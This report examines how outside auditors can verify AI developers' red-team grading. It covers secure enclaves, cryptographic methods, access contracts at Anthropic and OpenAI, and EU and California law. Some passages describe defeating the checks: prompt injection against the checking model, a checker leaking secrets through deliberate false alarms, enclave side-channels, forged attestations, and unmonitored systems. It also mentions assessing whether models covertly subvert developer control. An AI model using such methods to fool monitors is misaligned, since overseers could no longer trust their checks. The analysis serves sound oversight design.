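For comparison, a transcript of 12,000 characters takes up 96,000 bits in a standard text file. Even if an attacker compressed it to a tenth of that size, leaking it at one bit a week would take about 185 years.

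The limit is easy to exceed by accident. If a run can also fail visibly, it has three possible outcomes instead of two, and 52 runs can carry up to 82 bits. An answer's timing can also carry information, so the enclave should release each answer at a fixed hour. Appeals can leak more. In the prototype's design, a model inside the enclave writes a few words for the public log about each successful appeal, for example that someone corrected a misspelled name. Because the model chooses the words freely, they can carry dozens of bits. Having it choose from a fixed list of eight explanations would reduce that to three.

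Even a single bit can leak valuable information. A reader of *Auditor-in-a-Box* pointed out that an untrustworthy checking model could report a false violation exactly when it found the developer using a particular training technique. An appeal would later clear the developer, but the false report would already have revealed that the developer used the technique.

The same limit keeps useful information from the auditor. A "no" does not tell the auditor which transcript the developer misgraded or why. The model may have flagged a reply one point over the cutoff, a complete weapons recipe or, by mistake, an innocent reply. If there were exactly one error, the auditor could locate it with 14 more yes-or-no questions, starting with whether it is in the first half of the list, because halving the list 14 times is enough to search up to 16,384 transcripts. But the developer would have to sign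 each new question, and the auditor would learn only the transcript's serial number, not why the grade was wrong.

A plan that released up to 20 serial numbers would be more useful for this kind of audit. At 14 bits each, they would total at most 280 bits. The key holders could then decrypt those transcripts for a qualified reader, who would see whether the developer or the model had made the mistake.

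### What the trials have tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's first trial of an enclave with two organisations, held in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's questions, so neither side risked a real secret. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation, even with everyone on the same call.

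In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced a test in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects that included weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

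The enclave protected the auditor's test questions, but people still had to read the model's replies. AVERI, the auditor, decrypted the replies and its staff judged them, so the enclave gave AVERI private access to the raw results of its own test.

Google's code was a harder problem, because the company wanted to keep part of it secret and the evaluators needed to know that the code would not copy their prompts. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide passages of code if software can verify that those passages call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But rewriting Gemini's code to fit such a list would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code went unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted.

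Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that signed and verified the attestations, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the builds. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to confirm that Google could not see its prompts. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. The weaknesses are not evidence that anything leaked, but they left the evaluators with weaker proof than an enclave can provide in principle.

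### What it costs to run

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their enclave below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports a much higher overhead for unoptimised software, which took 1.87 times as long in an enclave on the same type of NVIDIA chip because of the encryption between that chip and the main processor.

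*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives prices for a slower system. The auditor and the developer each load encrypted files into an enclave, which tests the model and publishes one overall result. An attestation ties that result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's cloud without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

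| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, no GPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and running without a GPU multiplied it by another 22, so the prototype cost about 48 times as much as ordinary computing. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

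Even the slow version would cost much less than human readers. If the 9,900 transcripts averaged 3,000 tokens each, checking them all at these rates would cost about $1,700 and take one machine six months, or 27 machines a week. A person spending 15 minutes on each transcript would need 62 working weeks. But Llama 3.1 8B is far too weak to judge a chemical protocol, and a stronger model may need several GPUs at once, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

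### Methods that need no trusted chip

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to one another or to a trusted machine. Suppose three developers want to know how many successful attacks they found in total, but none will reveal its own number. The numbers are 9, 14 and 22. Each developer splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the others:

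| | Held by first | Held by second | Held by third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's 9 | 50 | 31 | 28 |
| Second developer's 14 | 72 | 90 | 52 |
| Third developer's 22 | 5 | 61 | 56 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 27 | 82 | 36 |

Each developer announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 145, and the last two digits, 45, are the total. No developer has seen enough parts to work out another's number. Two of them together could still find the third's by subtracting their own numbers from the total, and no method that reveals the total can prevent this.

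Adding split numbers is easy, but running a language model on them is extremely slow because the model performs billions of operations for each token. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, report that cryptographic methods of running language models take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 300-token explanation of one transcript would take nearly 17 hours. One-token verdicts on all 9,900 transcripts would take about 23 days, without allowing for the transcripts' length.

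In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. A standard example is a map that someone claims to have coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She swaps the colours at random, covers the map and lets a sceptic uncover any two neighbours. They repeat this many times, and the sceptic never learns the colouring because she swaps the colours before every round. If the map has 100 borders and one separates two countries of the same colour, a cheat has at most a 99% chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than a 1% chance of escaping it for 500 rounds.

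A developer could in principle use such a proof to show that an agreed grading program scored every committed transcript below the cutoff. The auditor would not have to trust a chip or the developer's staff. However, the developer would see all the inputs to the calculation, so the proof would not keep an auditor's questions secret. It would also be slow to produce. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, puts the slowdown for a language model at several orders of magnitude.

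| Method | What the parties have to trust | Cost of running a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The chip's manufacturer, the hardware and the approved software | From under 5% extra to 48 times the price in the trials above |
| Multi-party computation | The mathematics, and often that too many parties do not collude | Hundreds of seconds per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics | Several orders of magnitude slower |

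The cryptographic methods are practical for counting grades or matching serial numbers and give stronger guarantees, but only the enclave is fast enough for reading thousands of conversations. All three methods can show that a program ran correctly, but not that a language model's judgment is right. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to check whether colourings like the one above were valid, and it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are much better, but as Shumailov and colleagues point out, trust in a model still rests on experience with it, not on a mathematical proof.

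### Can the box replace a reader?

Enclaves have a long record of security flaws. Attackers have extracted secrets by measuring a chip's timing or memory use and by tampering with its voltage. Gloria Z also warns about attackers who can physically handle the machine, which matters if the developer or the auditor hosts it. A developer that extracted the chip's signing key could forge attestations for a check that never ran. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could do the same without having a chip.

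Set-up errors are more likely than a broken chip. Gloria Z suggests that the most common failure may be an incomplete measurement, where the hash doesn't cover a setting that affects the result. If the cutoff were in an unhashed settings file, the developer could raise it from 3 to 5 and the attestation would still match.

Running the same check on several makes of enclave would help protect against forged results, since the auditor could choose which attestation to believe. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that every enclave would hold the transcripts, so a single broken one could leak them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines an alternative with no digital component that both sides must trust. It relies mainly on random challenges and on repeating the computation to compare results. For a commercial audit between organisations with reputations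 to lose, a well-maintained enclave is probably good enough for most transcripts, though perhaps not for the few that contain usable instructions for making a weapon.

The checking model is less reliable than the chip. It can make mistakes, and someone can manipulate it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text it reads so that it will follow them. An open-weight checker makes this easier, because the developer can test wording on an identical copy until something works. Red-team transcripts are especially risky because they consist largely of text that experts wrote to make models misbehave, and some of it might mislead the checker even if nobody intended that.

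*Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes choosing the checking model at random from several when the run starts. An injection that works on only one of five models would fail four times out of five. Each side could also add its own secret filter to catch injections. The reader who warned about leaks through false alarms suggested a panel of five closed models from auditors in five countries, deciding by majority. Three of the five would have to collude to pass on a secret, and the developer would have no copies of the models to practise injections on.

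These defences don't help if transcripts are missing from the archive, because the enclave can examine only what it receives. Gloria Z describes a similar gap for machines, where an operator can show a valid attestation for one system while running a second, unmonitored one.

A program also checks only for what someone thought to specify. A weekly check on grades would not have caught the wrong answer about training that METR queried in 2025 or the cybersecurity incident that Anthropic's own search had missed.

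The design addresses both problems by keeping a human auditor with wide access. In *Auditor-in-a-Box*, someone from an organisation such as METR would spend time inside the company, see its data and part of its code, and decide which questions were worth asking. The auditor would turn each question into a program that returned a limited answer, perhaps one bit a week. On later visits, the auditor would confirm that the programs were still connected to the company's real systems and look for new questions. This wide access is meant to give some assurance that nothing important is happening outside the enclave, which the enclave itself can't provide.

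That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means the auditor still needs some raw access. The enclave could replace much of the repeated reading between visits if the question were precise and the auditor had tested the checking model on transcripts with known grades. How often the auditor would have to return is an open question. A developer could disconnect a program the day after a visit and reconnect it before the next one, so at least some visits should be unannounced.

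The 2026 prototype was not secure enough for real data. It could run example plans from start to finish on enclave hardware, but anyone could sign in as either party and see both sides' files. A restart could erase the plans and data, and nobody with a motive to break the system had tried to.

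## How contracts and company policies set access

An enclave can run only the questions that a developer has signed, and an auditor can make an unannounced visit only if the developer has agreed to let it in. Developers currently set both permissions mainly through private contracts and their own policies. Anthropic noted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published some rules of their own.

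### What an access agreement has to settle

An access agreement needs at least six terms. The table shows how a contract might fill them in for the audit of 10,000 attacks, in which the auditor reads 400 transcripts.

| Term | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Three named people who own no shares in the developer, one of them a chemist |
| Purpose | Checking whether the developer graded the attacks correctly |
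| Classes of material | The list of attempts, the grading rules and 400 transcripts that the auditor selects |
| Place and period | A clean room at the developer's office, for four weeks |
| Ownership of the auditor's work | The auditor owns its notes and any attacks it writes, and gives the developer a copy of the attacks |
| Publication | The auditor publishes its conclusion, after the developer has had 14 days to redact passages in categories that the contract lists |

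The purpose clause is hard to write because it can be too narrow or too broad. If the contract covers only grading and the chemist notices that a week of transcripts is missing, the developer could say that the gap is outside her remit. But if the purpose is as broad as "assessing safety", the developer has a reason to share less material. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor follow up on anything that affects the published claim, which here is the success rate.

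Ownership of red-team data is easy to overlook because the developer supplies most of it. But an auditor that runs its own attacks also produces some, and these attacks may be more dangerous than the developer's old ones because nobody has patched the weaknesses they exploit. Whoever controls the new attacks decides whether the auditor can reuse them and whether it can warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

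### Who controls an attack the auditor wrote

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors, which usually stay private. The excerpted terms give OpenAI a great deal of control over what an assessor produces.

Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts call the auditor the "Supplier" and its results "Supplier Work Product". Anything the auditor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. An auditor who writes a new attack while testing such a model may use it for non-commercial research or teaching, but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing it or disclosing it to anyone. Depending on the contract, the auditor either "retains" this right of use or receives it back from OpenAI under a licence. If OpenAI licenses the right back, it presumably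 owns the work.

The auditor therefore couldn't warn a rival developer about the attack without OpenAI's permission, even if the rival's model were already on sale and equally vulnerable. It also couldn't use the attack in a paid audit of that rival. An evaluator that works for several companies would have to keep a separate set of attacks for each, or stop using its best ones.

OpenAI's excerpts are less clear about when the restriction ends. Under one excerpt, whether a model counts as public depends on its status on the date of the proposed publication, so if OpenAI released the model in June, the auditor would have a stronger case for publishing in July. But the definition treats each version and snapshot separately, and OpenAI often gives assessors early versions. Results from attacking a version that OpenAI never released would still count as coming from a non-public model. Another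 excerpt ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. A third makes all of the assessor's work product confidential, whether or not the model was public. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, and they use different names for the parties, so they probably come from several kinds of agreement and may never all apply to the same auditor.

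An auditor keeps more control over attacks it brings to the audit. The contract excerpts exempt information the auditor can show it already held without restrictions. It could prove this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its whole collection of prompts before signing. The exemption would cover the old prompts but not the discovery that one of them works on the new model.

The contract's terms are confidential too. Casper and colleagues advise auditors to always disclose what access they had, but an auditor bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission.

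OpenAI argues that confidentiality agreements allow it to share non-public information. It says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on an assessment's results. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. These reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but outsiders can't count the ones it turned down or the criticisms that assessors left out to avoid a refusal.

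Letting the developer check a draft report for factual accuracy is useful because it can often spot mistakes that an outsider would miss. But this doesn't require a right of approval, which would give the developer the final say on any disputed fact. The auditor could send the draft, consider the developer's corrections, and publish any rejected corrections as the developer's reply.

The contracts could also protect secrets with narrower ownership rules. If attackers might use the prompt, the auditor could keep it confidential until the affected developers had patched their models, while remaining free to warn them. The contracts could keep trade secrets in the transcript, such as a hidden instruction, confidential for longer without restricting the prompt.

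### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic took a different approach in October 2026 by ranking evaluators in three tiers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describe the tiers.

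| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | – |
| Third | Roughly what an employee has | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic also works with Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, on more limited terms than METR's.

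According to Clubic, Anthropic says that evaluating an advanced model requires expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. An evaluator can supply only the first two. The other two depend on Anthropic, and an evaluator in the first tier has neither in full. Anthropic says new partners start with less while it finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. That is a sensible way to build trust, but until an evaluator moves up, readers should treat its published findings as ones that Anthropic has approved.

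The six METR employees in the third tier have desks and company hardware as well as access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team therefore doesn't have to know in advance which document to ask for. In its 2025 review, METR discovered an incorrect answer about training by asking a precise question. Under this arrangement, an Anthropic employee could also volunteer a correction that METR hadn't thought to ask about.

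Anthropic does not normally give external evaluators customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of its models (how their parts are arranged). The architecture would rarely help anyone check red-team results, and Anthropic fears that it could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

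The other two exclusions, for customer data and privileged records, could affect red-team data. If testers build an attack from a real customer's conversation, the transcript may count as customer data, and the auditor may need a redacted copy. How many records are privileged depends partly on how the company organises its work. If lawyers lead an incident investigation, the company may be able to claim privilege over records that METR could have read if engineers had led it.

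METR also keeps the team's work from its other staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This addresses much of the worry that an evaluator will carry one company's secrets to another, but it makes internal review harder, because if one of the six misreads a confidential document, only the other five can check it against the original.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but redactions in "narrow" categories can still remove most of a report's best evidence, as they did in METR's November assessment.

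Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The terms are therefore partly a result of bargaining, and an evaluator with less standing than METR might not get them.

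### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence.

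OpenAI starts with a question for each assessor and provides the access it considers necessary for an answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what may be available: source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
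|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including what the company's tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final |
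| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and the Frontier Model Forum would call it supplementation. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed to check OpenAI's claims.

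METR will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the training run. If it draws these samples itself, it can estimate how often OpenAI's monitors missed something. Its conclusions will cover only that run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will be able to read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, along with the models' raw chains of thought, and test the available models with some of their own tools. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security,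 confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

One restriction continues the approach of the 2025 contracts. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public won't find out if an internal model behaves worse than the released ones, although an internal model can do harm before its release.

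An auditor's access depends partly on which employees it can talk to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem quietly through Apollo.

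Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo explanation that Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody deleted 400 transcripts. Apollo could check the server logs for the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm the deletion. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat the engineer's account without independent evidence.

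This rule has some justification, since one employee may be mistaken or out of date, and a formal statement puts the company on record. But auditors interview staff partly to check the company's official answers, and under this rule they must take what they learn back to the company for another official answer. It would be fairer to let the auditor publish the employee's account, labelled as unconfirmed, alongside the company's response.

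OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because a damaging transcript will often also reveal something about a safeguard, so OpenAI could truthfully cite intellectual property. Apollo would have to record each refusal and the reason OpenAI gave in order to notice a pattern.

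These agreements are clearly better on transparency than the 2025 excerpts, which made the terms themselves confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency" rights, which let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### Short of "employee-like access"

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics compared the November terms with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the reporter of the public radio story that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging system in which staff talk to one another. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)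 objected that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff, controls much of what they can investigate and offers each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

Mowshowitz welcomed the projects and the choice of assessors but concluded that the access was nothing like an employee's. He reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI apparently said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees, even those on the approved list, may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

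OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

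As critics say, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference from Anthropic, which faced the same lack a month earlier but let its staff talk to METR much as they would to a colleague.

How much these limits matter depends on what each assessor is trying to establish. Transluce can probably judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests from the tests, results and transcripts it will have, without reading the company's messages. Apollo has a harder task because one of the claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and its access covers only agreed models and periods. A single clear case would disprove that claim, but Apollo could support it only for the models and periods it had seen. Slack messages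 might also mention odd incidents that the monitoring system never flagged. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

The most serious gap may be that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. An assessor would need nearly the access an employee has to check this, because written policies and selected test results can look perfect even when staff routinely work around the rules.

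### Rules based on roles and rules from evaluators

Companies could base access on each reader's job. Appendix C of the 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes role-based tiers, using a model borrowed from bank supervision. In the audit of 10,000 attacks, a role-based rule would divide the material between the statistician and the chemist much as least privilege does.

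Anthropic's tiers mainly reflect how much it trusts an organisation, while OpenAI's agreements reflect the scope of a project. Neither method alone distinguishes a harmless failed attack from a usable weapons protocol, or team members who can judge the protocol from those who can't. Role-based access could work within either system, since a company could admit an organisation first and then give each of its people only the access their job requires. But roles can't settle what an external auditor may publish. Internal auditors normally report to a company's management or board, so a scheme designed for them has little need to cover publication.

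Evaluators have started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common standard can't force a developer to share data, but it can make restrictive terms easier to recognise. If every evaluator reported its access under the same headings, readers could compare Transluce's six weeks with METR's time at Anthropic without having to interpret two differently written announcements.

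Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. An evaluator could then justify a request for access by showing which document it needed to test which claim. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Its own pilot, announced less than seven weeks later, follows the claim-based design but lets OpenAI withhold evidence relevant to those claims.

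METR made its proposals the day before Anthropic announced the three tiers. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. It wants more access for independent experiments on unreleased models. According to Mother Jones, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This is a useful definition of "employee-like" because it compares the auditor with a particular employee, and most employees of a large company can't read its most dangerous test results.

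These standards come from organisations that want access and may therefore underestimate the risk of leaks, just as companies may overestimate it in their rules. The standards are most convincing where meeting them reveals no secrets. For example, an auditor can list the requests a developer refused without describing what was in the files.

### Resident examiners with a contract

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already cited this precedent in September. Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect.

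METR's six employees, like bank examiners, can learn from daily contact what they would never find in a prepared report, but they have less authority. In the United States, the law lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. The bank can't dismiss examiners for asking questions it dislikes. METR can ask questions and publish criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

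*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published the detailed terms, and the promise not to veto reports addresses part of its argument. But a company that can't block a report may still be able to end the access needed for the next one. The essay also argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

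Size is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Rotation would help with the problem of social ties, but each new examiner would have to learn Anthropic's secrets, so more people could leak them.

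AI evaluators are also funded differently from bank examiners. American banks pay compulsory fees towards the cost of their supervision, so a bank can't punish a tough examiner by cancelling a payment. METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of Accenture's work. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations, which would make their funding more like that of bank supervision.

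METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its opinion of Anthropic and publicly criticise the redactions. Examination reports on individual American banks are normally confidential, and the public may learn of a problem only when the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Because METR can't issue orders, its influence comes mainly from publicity. Heavy redactions therefore weaken METR more than they would weaken a regulator, who can act on evidence that nobody else sees.

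A better contract could give embedded auditors some of the protection an examiner has. It could run for a fixed period that the developer can't cut short except for a proven breach of confidentiality, and it could let the auditor publish its findings after the contract ended. It could also require the developer to disclose publicly that it had ended an auditor's access, and why. The developer could still decline to renew the contract.

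## What the law requires, permits and forbids

A contract gives an auditor only the access that the developer agrees to, and the developer can let the contract lapse. The law can do more, but calls for "legal access" to red-team data often fail to distinguish between a government's power to demand the data, a private auditor's right to see it, and the auditor's permission to possess it. For example, the European Commission can order a company to hand over transcripts, but a private auditor such as METR can't. An auditor with a right to read a whole archive could still commit a crime by keeping one image from it.

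### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models adversarially and document the tests, and an annex calls for a detailed description of how they did the testing. The Act mentions red-teaming but not prompts, transcripts or answer keys.

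The Commission can still get the raw material under Article 91, a broader clause that lets it request the documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. If a company reported that 1% of attacks succeeded and the Commission doubted the grading, it could request a sample of transcripts. It has to state its purpose and specify what it wants, so a request for 400 transcripts by serial number would be easier to defend than a request for everything.

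If the documents don't provide enough information, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The office can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. METR or Apollo Research could gain access if appointed, but the right of access would belong to the Commission.

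Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for refusals. A developer that had 10,400 transcripts and supplied 10,000 would risk a fine even if every file it sent was genuine, though the Commission would first have to discover that some were missing.

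Article 78 requires officials and their experts to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it confidential and secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may find it harder to get records about a model that a company uses only internally.

### "Appropriate" access under the European code

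The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit about raw material. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report containing at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples show what a test looked like but give little evidence of how accurate the grading was. Even if all five were graded correctly, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 45%.

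The code also commits signatories to outside evaluation, with some exceptions, but it is much vaguer about what access a private evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues note that it calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these standards to their own three access levels, the lowest of which includes no transcripts. On that reading, a signatory could describe the access it gives as "appropriate" without letting anyone see the archive.

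### California registers auditors but does not let them in

California came close to requiring audits with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to LegiPlex, the bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. SB 53, which the state passed instead, relies on developers' own accounts. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties: developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to that office. Developers can meet all four without showing anyone a red-team transcript.

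In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count, but a scientific review of how dangerous a model is might not, so METR could perhaps continue reviewing risk reports without registering.

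Registered auditors must follow strict independence rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the past 12 months. They must also decline an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds relationships to that list, which might cover social ties like those METR has disclosed.

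SB 813 creates an optional higher rank for auditors, called the independent verification organisation. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers choose not to hire one and contains no right of access to developers' records. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That may persuade more developers to commission audits, but it also gives a developer worried about lawsuits a reason to prefer an undemanding auditor.

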